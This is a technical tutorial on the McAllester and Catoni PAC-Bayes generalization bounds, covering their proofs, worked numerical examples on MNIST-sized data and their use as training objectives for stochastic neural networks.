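# The McAllester and Catoni PAC-Bayes bounds and their use as training objectives for neural networks

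## Why a low training error is not yet a guarantee

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on how often a trained predictor will err on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's error on the training examples and on a measure of how far training moved it from a starting point fixed beforehand, both of which can be computed after training. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's phrase for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the theorems' prior and posterior distributions, which take their names from Bayesian statistics but do not require its assumptions. McAllester proved early results of this kind, valid for any prior, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), and Olivier Catoni published another form in 2007. Since 2017 researchers have used both forms to train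 and certify neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

### Risk, empirical error and the test-set bound

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label. We assume that n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. A loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction, most commonly 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a network with weights w, the risk R(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical error r(w) is the average loss on the n examples. We can compute r(w) but not R(w), because the distribution is unknown.

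Everything that follows assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and that the loss stays between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training, has no upper limit, so it does not meet the second assumption without modification. The i.i.d. assumption is harder to check. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of rain forecasting, where days well apart are roughly independent but neighbouring days are not. New data must also come from the same distribution as the training data. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and then has to handle tweets. The bounds discussed here do not cover that shift.

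Suppose now that someone fixes a network and only afterwards collects n examples. Each example then behaves like the flip of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(w). If the risk were p, the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes would be the binomial sum

Σ_{j=0..k} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j).

The test-set bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least δ. The confidence parameter δ is the probability, chosen in advance, with which one tolerates an unrepresentative sample. A looser version, due to Hoeffding, needs only a pocket calculator: with probability at least 1 − δ,

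R(w) ≤ r(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Langford's forecaster always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. With δ = 0.1 shared between an upper and a lower limit, the square-root formula places the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact binomial calculation places it between 0.30 and 0.47. The margin shrinks with more examples. If a network misclassifies 200 of 10,000 images, its true error rate at δ = 0.05 is at most 3.2% by the square-root formula and about 2.25% by the exact calculation. Neither calculation depends on the number of weights in the network.

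### What goes wrong when the examples also choose the network

The test-set bound assumes that the network was chosen independently of the data used to evaluate it, and training violates this assumption. Suppose 1,000 networks answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin flips, so that each has a risk of 50%. We test them all on the same ten questions and keep the best. The chance that at least one answers all ten correctly is 1 − (1 − 1/1024)^1000, or about 62%. For a network with no mistakes in ten, the exact test-set bound at δ = 0.05 gives a risk of at most 26%. This bound should fail at most one time in twenty, but here it fails more than half the time. It is valid for each network considered alone, but not for a network selected by its score on the same ten questions.

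Training examples are interchangeable with future ones only until they are used to select a network, because a different sample would have led to a different network. *Machine Learning* gives an extreme example, in which a learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd date, in a class of 2n students. If the learner may choose any rule, some rule fits n observed students perfectly. The learner can still only guess for the unobserved students, who make up at least half the class, so its risk is at least 1/4 even though its empirical error is zero.

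Neural networks come close to this case. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) recounts an experiment in which Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals trained networks with millions of weights on the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training error fell to nearly zero, and the networks still did well on new images. The same networks also reached nearly zero training error when the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones, which have no pattern to learn. A network with nearly zero training error may therefore classify new images well or no better than chance.

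The obvious remedy is to hold some examples back, train on the rest and apply the test-set bound. This works, but it leaves a smaller training set, and Langford notes that for some problems training without the held-out examples raises the risk from 0 to 0.5. The loss is serious with 30 to 60 examples in all, the range that *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studies. The alternative is a bound that stays valid when the same examples are used for both training and evaluation.

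### The price of a list

For a finite list the repair is short. Let someone write down M networks before the data arrive. For any one of them, Hoeffding's formula with δ/M in place of δ fails with probability at most δ/M. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound, so the chance of a failure anywhere on the list is at most M × δ/M = δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every network on the list satisfies

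R(w) ≤ r(w) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound also holds for the network with the lowest empirical error. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes ln M as the term added for learning which of M predictors is best. In the coin-flip example, the corrected limit for the selected network is 70%, which is true but too loose to be useful. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one network, 2.2 for the best of a thousand and 2.9 for the best of a million. The same formula applies to choosing among training settings on a validation set.

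The margin depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm, but the list of all networks of a given shape is so long that even its logarithm is large. A network shape with a million 32-bit weights allows 2^32,000,000 different networks, so ln M is about 22 million, and with 60,000 training examples the margin is roughly 13.6, or 1,360 percentage points. The bound is true but rules nothing out, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls a bound vacuous when it is larger than the maximum value of the loss. At the same precision and number of examples, the list argument becomes vacuous at about 5,400 weights.

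The classical theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis counts the different ways a class of networks can label a sample, rather than counting bits, because two networks that label the sample identically have the same training error. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the version of the bound that *Machine Learning* proves, 60,000 examples give a vacuous result once this dimension passes about 640. Sharper constants would raise this threshold but not remove it. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least the number of its weights, so bounds of this type need about as many examples as weights before they stop being vacuous. On MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a first hidden layer of 72 units is already too large, since with 784 pixels per image it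 has more than 56,000 weights.

Better algebra cannot fix this approach. If a class can label some set of 2n points in every possible way, then by the birthday argument there is a distribution on which a network from the class fits n examples perfectly but has an expected risk of at least 1/4. Any useful bound for large networks must therefore depend on something besides the size of the class, such as which networks training produced.

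### From a list to a prior and a posterior

The union bound also allows the failure budget δ to be split unevenly, with network w getting P(w)δ, as long as the shares P(w) sum to at most 1. The bound for network w then contains ln(1/P(w)) in place of ln M. Suppose Langford's forecaster had made its 38 errors on training data, and its owner had assigned "always no rain" a share of 0.1 before seeing that data. The square-root interval would then widen from 0.26–0.50 to 0.22–0.54.

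The prior P must be fixed without the examples used to compute the bound, but it need not be correct or reflect anyone's opinion, which is why Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks. The bound is valid for any such prior, but it is tighter if the prior happens to favour good networks and looser if it favours bad ones.

This fails for real-valued weights, because a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve for each weight, gives any exact setting of the weights probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids this problem by replacing the single network with a stochastic one. Training produces a distribution Q over weights, called the posterior, and the stochastic network draws new weights from Q each time it classifies an input. Its risk R(Q) and empirical error r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over weights drawn from Q. Q may come from any procedure, not only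 Bayes' rule.

The price of Q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_w Q(w) ln( Q(w) / P(w) ),

with an integral over densities when the weights are continuous. It is the average, under Q, of the log ratio of Q to P. It is never negative, it is zero only when Q = P, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P has none.

Suppose P is uniform over 1,000 networks, so that P(w) = 0.001 for each. If Q puts all its probability on one network, the sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.001) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which equals the union-bound term for a list of 1,000 networks. If Q is uniform over 100 of the networks, each of the hundred terms is 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001), and the sum is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This equals the union-bound term for a list of ten, because choosing Q amounts to choosing one of ten blocks of 100 networks. If Q puts 90% of its probability on one network and spreads the remaining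 10% evenly over the other 999, the sum is about 5.9. If Q equals P, the sum is 0, since no selection has taken place.

*Machine Learning* splits the divergence into the average of ln(1/P(w)) under Q, minus the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out Q is. For the hundred networks, this is ln 1,000 − ln 100. If a hundred networks fit the examples equally well, there is no reason in the data to prefer one of them, and spreading Q over all of them lowers the divergence without raising r(Q). The notes compare VC theory to a buffet where guests pay a fixed sum, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay for what they took. For a network with millions of weights the difference can be decisive, because the PAC-Bayes penalty depends on how far Q has moved from P, not directly on the number of available networks.

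### What "for all Q at once" means

The McAllester and Catoni bounds have the same form, though their proofs differ in detail. For any P and δ fixed before the n examples are drawn, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every Q simultaneously satisfies the bound that R(Q) is at most a function of r(Q), KL(Q‖P), n and δ.

The test-set bound holds for each network separately. Each network has its own set of misleading samples, with total probability at most δ, and training on a sample may well find a network for which that sample is misleading, as happened with the coin flips. A PAC-Bayes theorem puts "for all Q" inside the probability statement, so a single set of misleading samples, with total probability at most δ, is shared by every Q. For any sample outside this set, the inequality holds however Q was chosen, including by running gradient descent on that sample for a long time.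 As Foong and colleagues observe, it holds even when Q is chosen by minimising the bound itself, which makes it possible to use the bound as a training objective.

Q may depend on the examples in the bound, but P and any free constant in the formula, such as the one in Catoni's bound, may not, unless a further union bound covers the choice. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the examples and applies to the average over Q, so a single network drawn from Q may do worse than R(Q).

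## McAllester's bound and its proof

McAllester's bound makes that function explicit. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and fix the prior P, the confidence parameter δ and the number of examples n (at least 8) before drawing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

In McAllester's bound, KL(Q‖P) replaces the ln M from the bound for a list of M networks. The bound also adds the term ln(2√n), which grows slowly with n and is only 7.6 at a million examples.

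The example used throughout this section takes n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.05. Suppose the trained posterior has an empirical error of 2% and a KL divergence of 1,000 from the prior. Then ln(2√n/δ) is about 9.2, the fraction under the root is 1,009.2/120,000, and its square root is 0.092, so the risk is at most 11.2%. Omitting the last step of the proof gives a bound of 5.7% from the same four numbers, with no further assumption. That step introduces the square root and is loose when errors are small.

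### The constants from 1998 to 2004

McAllester presented the earliest of these theorems at a conference in July 1998. One was the union bound with uneven shares, for a countable list of networks. Another covered stochastic networks drawn from the prior after it is restricted to a set U of networks and rescaled. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes this earlier result. The even draw from 100 of the 1,000 networks was an example. For such a Q, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(U)).

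The extension to arbitrary posteriors came a year later, from McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*. In the notation used here the theorem reads

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

Langford, Seeger and Megiddo quoted the theorem with these constants in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* in 2001, and McAllester proved it with the same constants in his 2003 paper. According to a footnote in that paper, the 1999 argument was less direct. It first bounded the gap between risk and empirical error by roughly the average under Q of √(ln(Q(w)/P(w))/(2n)), and only then moved the average inside the root. Robert Schapire suggested the direct argument.

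John Langford and Matthias Seeger then replaced the plain difference between r(Q) and R(Q) with the binary kl. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) dates their work to 2001. Alquier calls the resulting bound central to the theory, since many others follow from it. The modern constant comes from Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013), which first appeared in 2004. The version Maurer set out to improve limits the binary kl to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2n))/(n − 1). Maurer's bound replaces ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and n − 1 with n.

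Maurer calls the gain "not spectacular", though it looks better in terms of δ. At n = 10,000, a limit that the older formula guaranteed with a failure probability of 1/100 now holds with a failure probability below 1/10,000. In our example the constants hardly matter, since McAllester's 2003 formula gives 11.20% and the modern one 11.17%. The difference is noticeable only when Q is very close to P. At a KL divergence of zero, the margin is 1.15 percentage points with the 2003 formula and 0.88 with the modern one.

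### Change of measure

The proof needs a way to express how badly a sample misrepresents a given network. For two numbers q and p between 0 and 1, the binary kl is

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The quantity kl(q‖p) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one with probability p. It is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. For a network with weights w, write g(w) = n·kl(r(w)‖R(w)). We cannot compute g(w), because R(w) is unknown, but we can bound the average of g(w) under Q.

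The tool for this is the change-of-measure inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. With E_Q and E_P for averages over weights drawn from Q and from P, it holds for any function g and every Q:

E_Q[g(w)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^{g(w)}].

*Proof.* As *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) does, we compare Q with a modified prior. Multiply P(w) by e^{g(w)} and rescale so that the total is 1; call the result P_g. Putting P_g into the definition of the KL divergence gives

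KL(Q‖P_g) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g(w)] + ln E_P[e^{g(w)}].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and rearranging it gives the inequality.

The derivation also shows that the gap between the two sides of the inequality at this step is exactly KL(Q‖P_g). Suppose there are only two networks, each with prior probability 1/2, and g is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. If Q puts all its probability on the second, the left side is 4 and the right side is 4.02. If Q puts it all on the first, the left side is 0 and the right side is still 4.02. So the inequality is nearly exact when Q concentrates on the networks whose training errors are furthest from their true risks, and loose when Q avoids them. Training does favour networks whose training errors are below their true risks, but it rarely concentrates Q on the most extreme of them, so some slack is likely. The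 amount cannot be computed, because g depends on the unknown risks.

So far everything is algebra. It holds for every sample and would hold even if P had been chosen by looking at the data.

### The exponential moment under the prior

The right side of the inequality contains E_P[e^{g(w)}], which varies with the sample. We next show that its average over samples is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the examples, we can swap the two averages, drawing w from P first and then drawing the sample. The examples are then independent of w, as in the test-set bound, so the number of mistakes k follows the binomial distribution with error probability R(w).

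When the network makes k mistakes, e^{g(w)} equals

(k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) / ( R(w)^k (1 − R(w))^(n−k) ).

The binomial probability of k mistakes is C(n, k) R(w)^k (1 − R(w))^(n−k). Multiplying the two cancels the unknown risk, and the average over samples is

Σ_{k=0..n} C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

This sum is the same for every network whose risk lies strictly between 0 and 1, which makes the binary kl convenient. Each term is the chance that a coin with heads probability k/n shows exactly k heads in n tosses. Each of the n + 1 terms is at most 1, so the sum is at most n + 1. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state the bound with ln((n + 1)/δ) for this or an equivalent reason. Maurer estimates the terms with Stirling's formula for factorials and bounds the sum by 2√n for n ≥ 8. For ten examples, the sum is 4.66, compared with 6.3 from Maurer's bound and 11 from n + 1.

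A sharper estimate of the sum would barely improve the bound. Before rounding, Maurer's estimate is about √(πn/2) + 2, which is 309 for our example, compared with 490 for 2√n. Using it would reduce the numerator of 1,009 by only 0.46. Maurer also proves that the sum is at least √n, so no sharper estimate of it could remove the dependence on n. Other bounds depend less on n, or not at all, but they multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1, which outweighs the gain when the KL divergence is large.

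The binomial probabilities require independent examples from one distribution. Laviolette, in *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, identifies this as the exact line where the kl bound breaks down for other data, although the more general theorem behind it still holds. The bound also holds for losses between 0 and 1, such as a graded score. The function e^{n·kl} is convex, so replacing each graded loss with a coin flip of the same mean can only raise the function's average, and the coin-flip case is the one just computed. This replacement makes the bound somewhat loose for graded losses.

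The proof can fail if P depends on the examples. In the example of 1,000 coin-flipping networks and ten questions, someone could choose as "prior" the distribution that puts all its probability on the network with the best score. With probability 62%, that network answers all ten questions correctly while its risk is 50%. When this happens, e^{g(w)} is 2^10 = 1,024, so its average over samples is at least 638, whereas the proof needs 4.66. The proof's swap of averages is invalid here because the weights are no longer independent of the questions.

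The sample size n must also be fixed in advance, because the sum above is for a single n. Chugg and colleagues point out that the usual bounds are invalid when the sample size depends on the data, so the theorem gives no guarantee to someone who keeps collecting examples until the bound looks good enough. They prove versions that hold at all sample sizes at once. For bounds of the kl type, these versions are looser by at most a constant factor and a term that grows like ln ln n.

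### Markov's inequality and the kl bound

Markov's inequality concerns any random quantity that is never negative: the probability that it exceeds its average divided by δ is at most δ. Applied to E_P[e^{g(w)}], it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

E_P[e^{g(w)}] ≤ 2√n/δ.

Q does not appear in this statement, so the final bound holds for all Q at once. Maurer names Markov's inequality as the loosest step of the proof, but it contributes only the term ln(1/δ) to the bound. This term is 3.0 at δ = 0.05 and 13.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so choosing a much smaller δ barely loosens the bound in our example.

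Putting the pieces together, on that event every Q satisfies

E_Q[n·kl(r(w)‖R(w))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

The left side is an average over networks of a divergence for each. We want the divergence between the averages r(Q) and R(Q). The binary kl is convex in its two arguments jointly, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence between the averages is never larger than the average divergence. Hence

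kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Jensen's inequality holds with equality if all networks drawn from Q have the same risk and the same empirical error, and the gap grows as they differ more. The gap should be small for a posterior that only slightly perturbs the weights of one trained network.

The same argument works with other convex functions in place of the binary kl, as long as one can bound the exponential moment. Pascal Germain and colleagues proved this general theorem, and Catoni's bound is another special case of it. Alquier interprets the evidence as showing that no other choice of function gives a smaller bound on average than the binary kl, except possibly by reducing the ln(2√n) term.

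### Inverting the binary kl

Under the kl bound, kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most b = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, and we have to convert this into an upper limit on R(Q). With r(Q) held fixed, kl(r(Q)‖p) is zero at p = r(Q) and increases as p grows towards 1. The upper limit on the risk is therefore the largest p for which kl(r(Q)‖p) ≤ b.

No closed formula gives p in general, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. In our example, b = 0.01682 and r(Q) = 0.02. Trial risks of 10% and 6% give binary kl values of 0.0513 and 0.0189, which are above b. Trial risks of 5% and 5.7% give 0.0121 and 0.01677, which are below b, so p is about 5.7%. Starting from the interval between 2% and 100%, twenty halvings narrow p to within about one millionth. A careful implementation reports the upper end of the final interval so that rounding never makes the guarantee too strong. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error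 Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Seeger, 2002) recommends Newton's method, which is also easy to use because the function is convex.

The kl bound also gives a lower limit on the risk. In the example, the smallest p that satisfies the bound is 0.4%. This limit holds on the same event as the upper limit of 5.7%, so it needs no extra share of δ.

### Pinsker's inequality and small errors

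Pinsker's inequality turns the kl bound into a formula:

kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

If kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most b, then 2(R(Q) − r(Q))² is also at most b, so R(Q) is at most r(Q) + √(b/2). This proves McAllester's bound as stated at the beginning of this section.

McAllester's 2003 proof works directly with the squared gap between risk and empirical error instead of the binary kl. It shows that the average of e^{(2n−1)(R(w) − r(w))²} over samples is at most 4n, then applies Markov's inequality and the change of measure in the same way. The term ln n + 2 in the bound comes from rounding up ln(4n). The bound is as loose for small errors as one obtained through Pinsker's inequality, because the 4n estimate already contains the loose step.

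Pinsker's inequality has the right constant for error rates near one half but much too small a constant for error rates near zero, where counts of mistakes fluctuate far less. When q and p are close, kl(q‖p) is approximately (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single coin flip. For a fair coin the variance is 1/4, and the approximation is Pinsker's 2(p − q)². At p = 0.02 the approximation is 25.5(p − q)², almost thirteen times as large. Langford attributes the same effect in the test-set bound to the shrinking variance of the binomial distribution.

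With zero empirical error the contrast is sharpest. Then kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), and inversion has a closed form after all:

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^{−b} ≤ b = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

With no training mistakes, the kl form shrinks like KL/n and the square-root form like √(KL/(2n)). Certifying a risk of at most 1% with a KL divergence of 1,000 then takes about 100,000 examples with the kl form and about 5.1 million with the square-root form.

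The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger KL divergence, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 throughout.

| KL(Q‖P) | Square root, r(Q) = 2% | kl inversion, r(Q) = 2% | Square root, r(Q) = 0 | kl inversion, r(Q) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 5.7% | 9.2% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 30.9% | 21.2% | 28.9% | 15.4% |

In the square-root columns, the margin over the empirical error grows by a factor of about three (roughly √10) for each tenfold rise in the KL divergence. With kl inversion at r(Q) = 2%, the margin goes from 1.0 to 3.7 to 19.2 percentage points, which is faster than square-root growth but slower than proportional growth. The kl form always gives the smaller limit, but its relative advantage shrinks as the limit approaches 50%. With a KL divergence of 1,000 and an empirical error of 40%, the square-root form gives 49.2% and the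 kl form gives 49.1%.

Alquier stresses that the 1/n regime matters for neural networks because deep networks usually classify their training data perfectly. But a trained network that makes no mistakes may make some once its weights vary at random, and the zero-error columns apply only if the random networks also make none.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

Pinsker's inequality is a deterministic statement about two numbers, so the square-root bound and the kl bound hold on the same event, and δ need not be divided between them. One can train a network by minimising the square-root bound, which has simple derivatives, and then report the smaller bound from kl inversion. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, which preserves more of the kl bound's advantage at small errors, gives another training objective, used in PAC-Bayes with Backprop.

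Which Q would minimise McAllester's formula if we could search over all distributions? For a finite set of networks McAllester proves that the answer is a Gibbs distribution, which gives each network the weight

Q(w) ∝ P(w) e^{−β r(w)}, with β = 2√( (2n − 1)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) ).

The best posterior therefore weights each network by its prior probability times a factor that decreases exponentially with its training error. If this posterior had the same KL divergence as our example, β would be about 22,000, and each additional mistake among the 60,000 training examples would multiply a network's weight by about 0.69.

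The formula is circular, though, because β depends on the KL divergence of Q, which depends on β. McAllester notes that several values of β can satisfy the equation and that the bound can have several local minima. Catoni's bound avoids the circularity by fixing a constant in advance, and with a well-chosen constant it is also close to 5.7% on the example.

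## Catoni's bound and its free parameter

That constant is a positive number λ. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and fix P, δ and λ before drawing the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

Alquier opens his tutorial with this linear form and traces it to a preprint that Olivier Catoni wrote before his 2007 monograph. In the monograph itself, Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved a sharper bound under the same conditions:

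R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ].

In both formulas, one more mistake on the training examples raises the bound as much as an extra λ/n units of KL divergence. Neither formula contains the ln(2√n) term of McAllester's bound, but each holds only for a value of λ fixed before the training data are seen.

### Where the proofs depart from McAllester's

Both proofs follow the steps of McAllester's and differ from it in the choice of the function g(w).

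For the linear form, take g(w) = λ(R(w) − r(w)). Hoeffding's lemma states that the average of e^{g(w)} over samples is at most e^{λ²/(8n)} for any loss between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality and the change of measure then give, for every Q at once,

λ(R(Q) − r(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ),

and dividing by λ finishes the proof. It needs no Jensen step, because g is linear in the risk and the empirical error. The 8 reflects a worst case: Hoeffding's lemma allows every network the variance of a fair coin, so the linear form is loose for small errors for the same reason as Pinsker's inequality.

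Catoni's own form replaces the worst case with an exact calculation. Each training example multiplies e^{−λ r(w)} by e^{−λ/n} if the network gets it wrong, which happens with probability R(w), and by 1 otherwise. The examples are independent, so the average of e^{−λ r(w)} over samples is (1 − R(w)(1 − e^{−λ/n}))^n. Now take

g(w) = −λ r(w) − n ln( 1 − R(w)(1 − e^{−λ/n}) ).

The average of e^{g(w)} is then exactly 1 for every network, whatever its risk, where McAllester's proof had 2√n. (For graded losses it is at most 1, by the coin-flip replacement used before.) The function −ln(1 − cp) is convex in p for c between 0 and 1, so Jensen's inequality allows R(Q) in place of the individual risks:

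−n ln( 1 − R(Q)(1 − e^{−λ/n}) ) ≤ λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

Solving for R(Q) gives the bound. Catoni remarks that earlier versions of his study used a Bernstein-type approximation at this step, and that the exact average turned out to be simpler and tighter.

A slightly weaker version is easier to read. Since 1 − e^{−x} is at most x,

R(Q) ≤ (λ/n) / (1 − e^{−λ/n}) × [ r(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ ].

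In Catoni's bound, a larger λ multiplies the empirical error by a factor above 1, whereas the linear form adds λ/(8n) regardless of the empirical error. Setting λ = n ln 2 gives the simple bound R(Q) ≤ 1.39 r(Q) + 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 6.1% in the running example.

### The standing example

For the example with n = 60,000, δ = 0.05, an empirical error of 2% and a KL divergence of 1,000, the table gives both forms for several values of λ, each treated as if it had been fixed in advance.

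| λ/n | Linear form | Catoni's own form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| 0.37 | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 1.09 | 17.2% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 9.4% |

The linear form is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which is about 21,900 here. At that λ, the two terms that depend on λ are equal and add to √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)), which is McAllester's margin without the ln(2√n). That is why 11.1% is close to the square-root bound's 11.2%.

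Catoni's own form is smallest at λ/n near 1.09, or λ of about 65,000, where it agrees with kl inversion to the first decimal. Halving or doubling this λ gives a bound of 6.5% or 6.6%, so a rough guess loosens it by less than a percentage point.

Simple rules for choosing λ can give a much looser bound in the linear form. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, point out that with λ = n the term λ/(8n) is always 1/8, so the bound never falls below 12.5%. With λ = √n the bound converges to the empirical error as n grows, but in the example √n is 245 and the KL term alone is 409%.

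### The Gibbs posterior

For fixed λ, both bounds increase with the single quantity λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so the same Q minimises both. The identity behind the change of measure, with −λ r(w) as the function g, gives

λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q_λ) − ln E_P[e^{−λ r(w)}], where Q_λ(w) ∝ P(w) e^{−λ r(w)}.

The last term does not depend on Q, and the divergence KL(Q‖Q_λ) is zero only when Q = Q_λ, so Q_λ is the exact minimiser. This distribution, the Gibbs posterior, weights each network by its prior probability times an exponential penalty on its training error. McAllester's formula led to a posterior of the same form, but its exponent depended on the posterior itself. In Catoni's bound, λ is a known number and the minimiser is unique.

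If two networks have equal prior probability and make 1,200 and 1,203 mistakes on the 60,000 examples, the second gets about 4% of the first one's weight at λ/n = 1.09, and a third of it at the best λ for the linear form.

The identity also gives the price of using some other posterior. Any Q pays an extra KL(Q‖Q_λ), exactly as if its divergence from the prior were that much larger. At λ/n = 1.09 in the example, 100 extra units would raise Catoni's limit from 5.7% to 5.9%. This matters because nobody can write down the Gibbs posterior of a large neural network: its normalising constant is an average over all settings of the weights. Catoni suggests Monte Carlo sampling. The usual substitute is to search a simpler family, most often independent bell curves. If the prior gives each of d weights mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the posterior has the vector of means m and a common standard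 deviation s, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

Training adjusts m and s by gradient descent. The second term can be large. Halving the standard deviation of a million weights adds about 318,000 to it even if no mean moves, which is more than five times the number of MNIST training images.

### Temperature

Catoni subtitled his monograph *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*. In statistical mechanics, a Gibbs measure describes a system of particles with a given energy function and temperature. Catoni treats the training error as the energy and λ as the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the system is infinitely hot and the Gibbs posterior equals the prior. As λ grows, the system cools and the posterior concentrates on the networks with the fewest training mistakes. The minimum of r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ over Q is −(1/λ) ln E_P[e^{−λ r(w)}], which physicists call the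 free energy.

The derivative of −ln E_P[e^{−λ r(w)}] with respect to λ is the empirical error of the Gibbs posterior at that λ. The free energy is therefore the average empirical error of the Gibbs posterior as λ rises from 0, where the posterior equals the prior, to its final value. If the posterior in the running example were the Gibbs posterior at λ = 65,000, this average would be 3.5%, compared with an error of 2% at λ = 65,000 itself. A prior under which the error falls at small λ gives a low average and a tight bound.

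Catoni uses the same identity, with the true risk in place of the training error, to study how fast λ should grow with the sample size n. The expected risk of the Gibbs posterior approaches the lowest risk available if λ grows without limit while λ/n shrinks to zero.

### The link with variational Bayes

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p(y|x, w), which for a classifier is the cross-entropy, then the sum of the training losses is minus the log-probability that the network assigns to all the training labels together. With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to total 1, as in Bayes' rule. Germain and colleagues show that the minimum of n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood to compare models.

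Variational Bayes replaces the exact posterior with the nearest member of a simple family, which it finds by maximising the evidence lower bound. This bound is the expected log-likelihood under Q minus KL(Q‖P), which equals −(n r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)). Minimising Catoni's objective is the same as maximising an evidence lower bound whose KL term is multiplied by n/λ. Someone who already trains a Bayesian neural network this way therefore has to change only one coefficient to use Catoni's objective.

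Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Germain and colleagues restrict the prior to networks whose loss stays within a fixed range, and rescale the loss to fit the theorem. If the loss lies between 0 and b, Bayes' rule corresponds to λ/n = b, which can be far from the best choice. For example, if a network never gives the correct label a probability below 1/10,000, b is 9.2. With a training cross-entropy of 0.1 and the KL divergence and sample size of the standing example, Catoni's bound on the expected cross-entropy is 1.01 at λ/n = 9.2 and 0.38 at λ/n = 1.38. At λ/n = 1.38, the KL term has almost seven times the weight it has in the ordinary evidence lower bound.

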